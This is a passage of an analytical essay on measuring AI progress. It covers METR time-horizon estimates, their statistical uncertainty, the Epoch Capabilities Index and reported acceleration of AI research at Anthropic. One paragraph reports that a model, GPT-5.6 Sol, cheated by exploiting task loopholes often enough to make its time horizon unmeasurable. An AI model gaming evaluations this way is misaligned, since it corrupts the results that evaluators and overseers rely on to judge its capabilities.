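METR's original data can't settle the matter, because too few of its tasks are long enough to measure current AI systems. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 have times recorded from people who completed them, and METR estimated the rest.

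With so few long tasks, the 50% point depends heavily on the fitted curve. In a March analysis, METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better. Without occasional failures on trivial tasks, the fitted curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks had an even larger effect, lowering the horizon to about seven hours.

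Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR (2026) detected cheating, such as exploiting loopholes in a task, at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same way. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Research & Development World reports that counting it as success gave over 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding them also discarded results from some of the most informative tasks.

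If horizons had doubled every 129 days since Opus 4.6, the best system would have reached about 25 hours by then. The same test results fit a plateau, growth somewhat above the trend, or a dramatic acceleration, depending on how cheating is treated. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were all 50% too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in these human times and for people who tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would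 distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look too short, and the measured growth would be too slow.

METR's data up to May 2026 support exponential growth, probably faster since 2023 or 2024. They are good evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but they can't exclude one of a few days. METR says its estimate of a single time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and an S-curve at its midpoint is only a factor of two below the exponential it first followed.

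Other sets of tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest AI systems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which AI systems must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that horizons on this test could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This forecast underestimated growth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes and nearly saturates the test.

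### Longer and messier tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is further evidence against a plateau in 2026, at least for tasks where a program can check the answer.

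AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The AI systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies improve their models partly by rewarding correct answers in training, which is harder when nobody can quickly check the answers. So progress could be exponential in programming but much slower in choosing what research to do, and the time horizon mostly measures the kind of work that suits AI best.

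Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has made the measure misleading. He compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027's curve would predict. METR had earlier found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

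Naam's evidence matters because the arguments about takeoff are about real research. But four months is too short to distinguish a plateau from slower exponential growth, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. His comparison shows that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to all research, but it doesn't establish a ceiling.

### Equal multiples and equal steps

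Exponential growth in time horizons is only as meaningful as the scale used to measure them. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems.

Researchers found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. A system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

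Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to a length of time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to those on METR's chart. Because METR's formula cuts straight through the flat stretch, its chart tracks ability well, even where it is a poor measure of how long a task AI can do.

In their model, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on any given task by a fixed factor. The chess ratings in Felten's argument work the same way, with a fixed gain in rating multiplying the odds of winning. A steady rise in ability and an exponential rise in METR's time horizons can therefore describe the same progress on different scales, so a claim that the trend is exponential should specify the units.

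Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. AI 2027's forecasters expected the relationship between length and difficulty to flatten for long tasks, but METR's tasks show no clear flattening between half an hour and about a day. Even if AI ability kept improving at the same pace, time horizons could grow much faster if the relationship flattened for longer tasks, and would level off if it steepened. They could therefore level off without a slowdown in AI, even though a time horizon has no built-in maximum.

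### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. It uses a similar statistical method to estimate together the difficulty of many tests and the ability of AI systems, which puts results from easy and hard tests on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that its points are harder to interpret than hours of human work.

Epoch AI, which publishes the index, reports that the best score has risen by roughly 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. This linear trend is consistent with METR's exponential one. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of seven points per tripling of algorithmic efficiency, 15 points correspond to a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency. This suggests that points may behave like a logarithm, in which case steady gains in points reflect exponential growth in an underlying quantity such as algorithmic efficiency.

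The steady rise is evidence against a plateau, because the yearly gain would shrink as AI approached a ceiling. It is also evidence that progress in publicly available AI has not accelerated for a sustained period since 2024. But an S-curve far below its ceiling would look just as straight on this scale, so the index can't rule out a distant ceiling. It also can't rule out an acceleration that has only just begun.

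There is some evidence of such an acceleration inside Anthropic. In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of how the company uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research.

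The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and thezvi thinks this rules out that reading. Outsiders can't fully check this because METR had to leave parts of its analysis out of the published report.

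If points are logarithmic, a steeper line means a higher growth rate. A single logistic curve can't produce an increase in growth rate, but a new S-curve that starts on top of an old one can, as can a hyperbola or a single step up to a faster exponential. After a single step, Anthropic's scores would keep rising at about the new rate, whereas on a hyperbola the rate would soon increase again.
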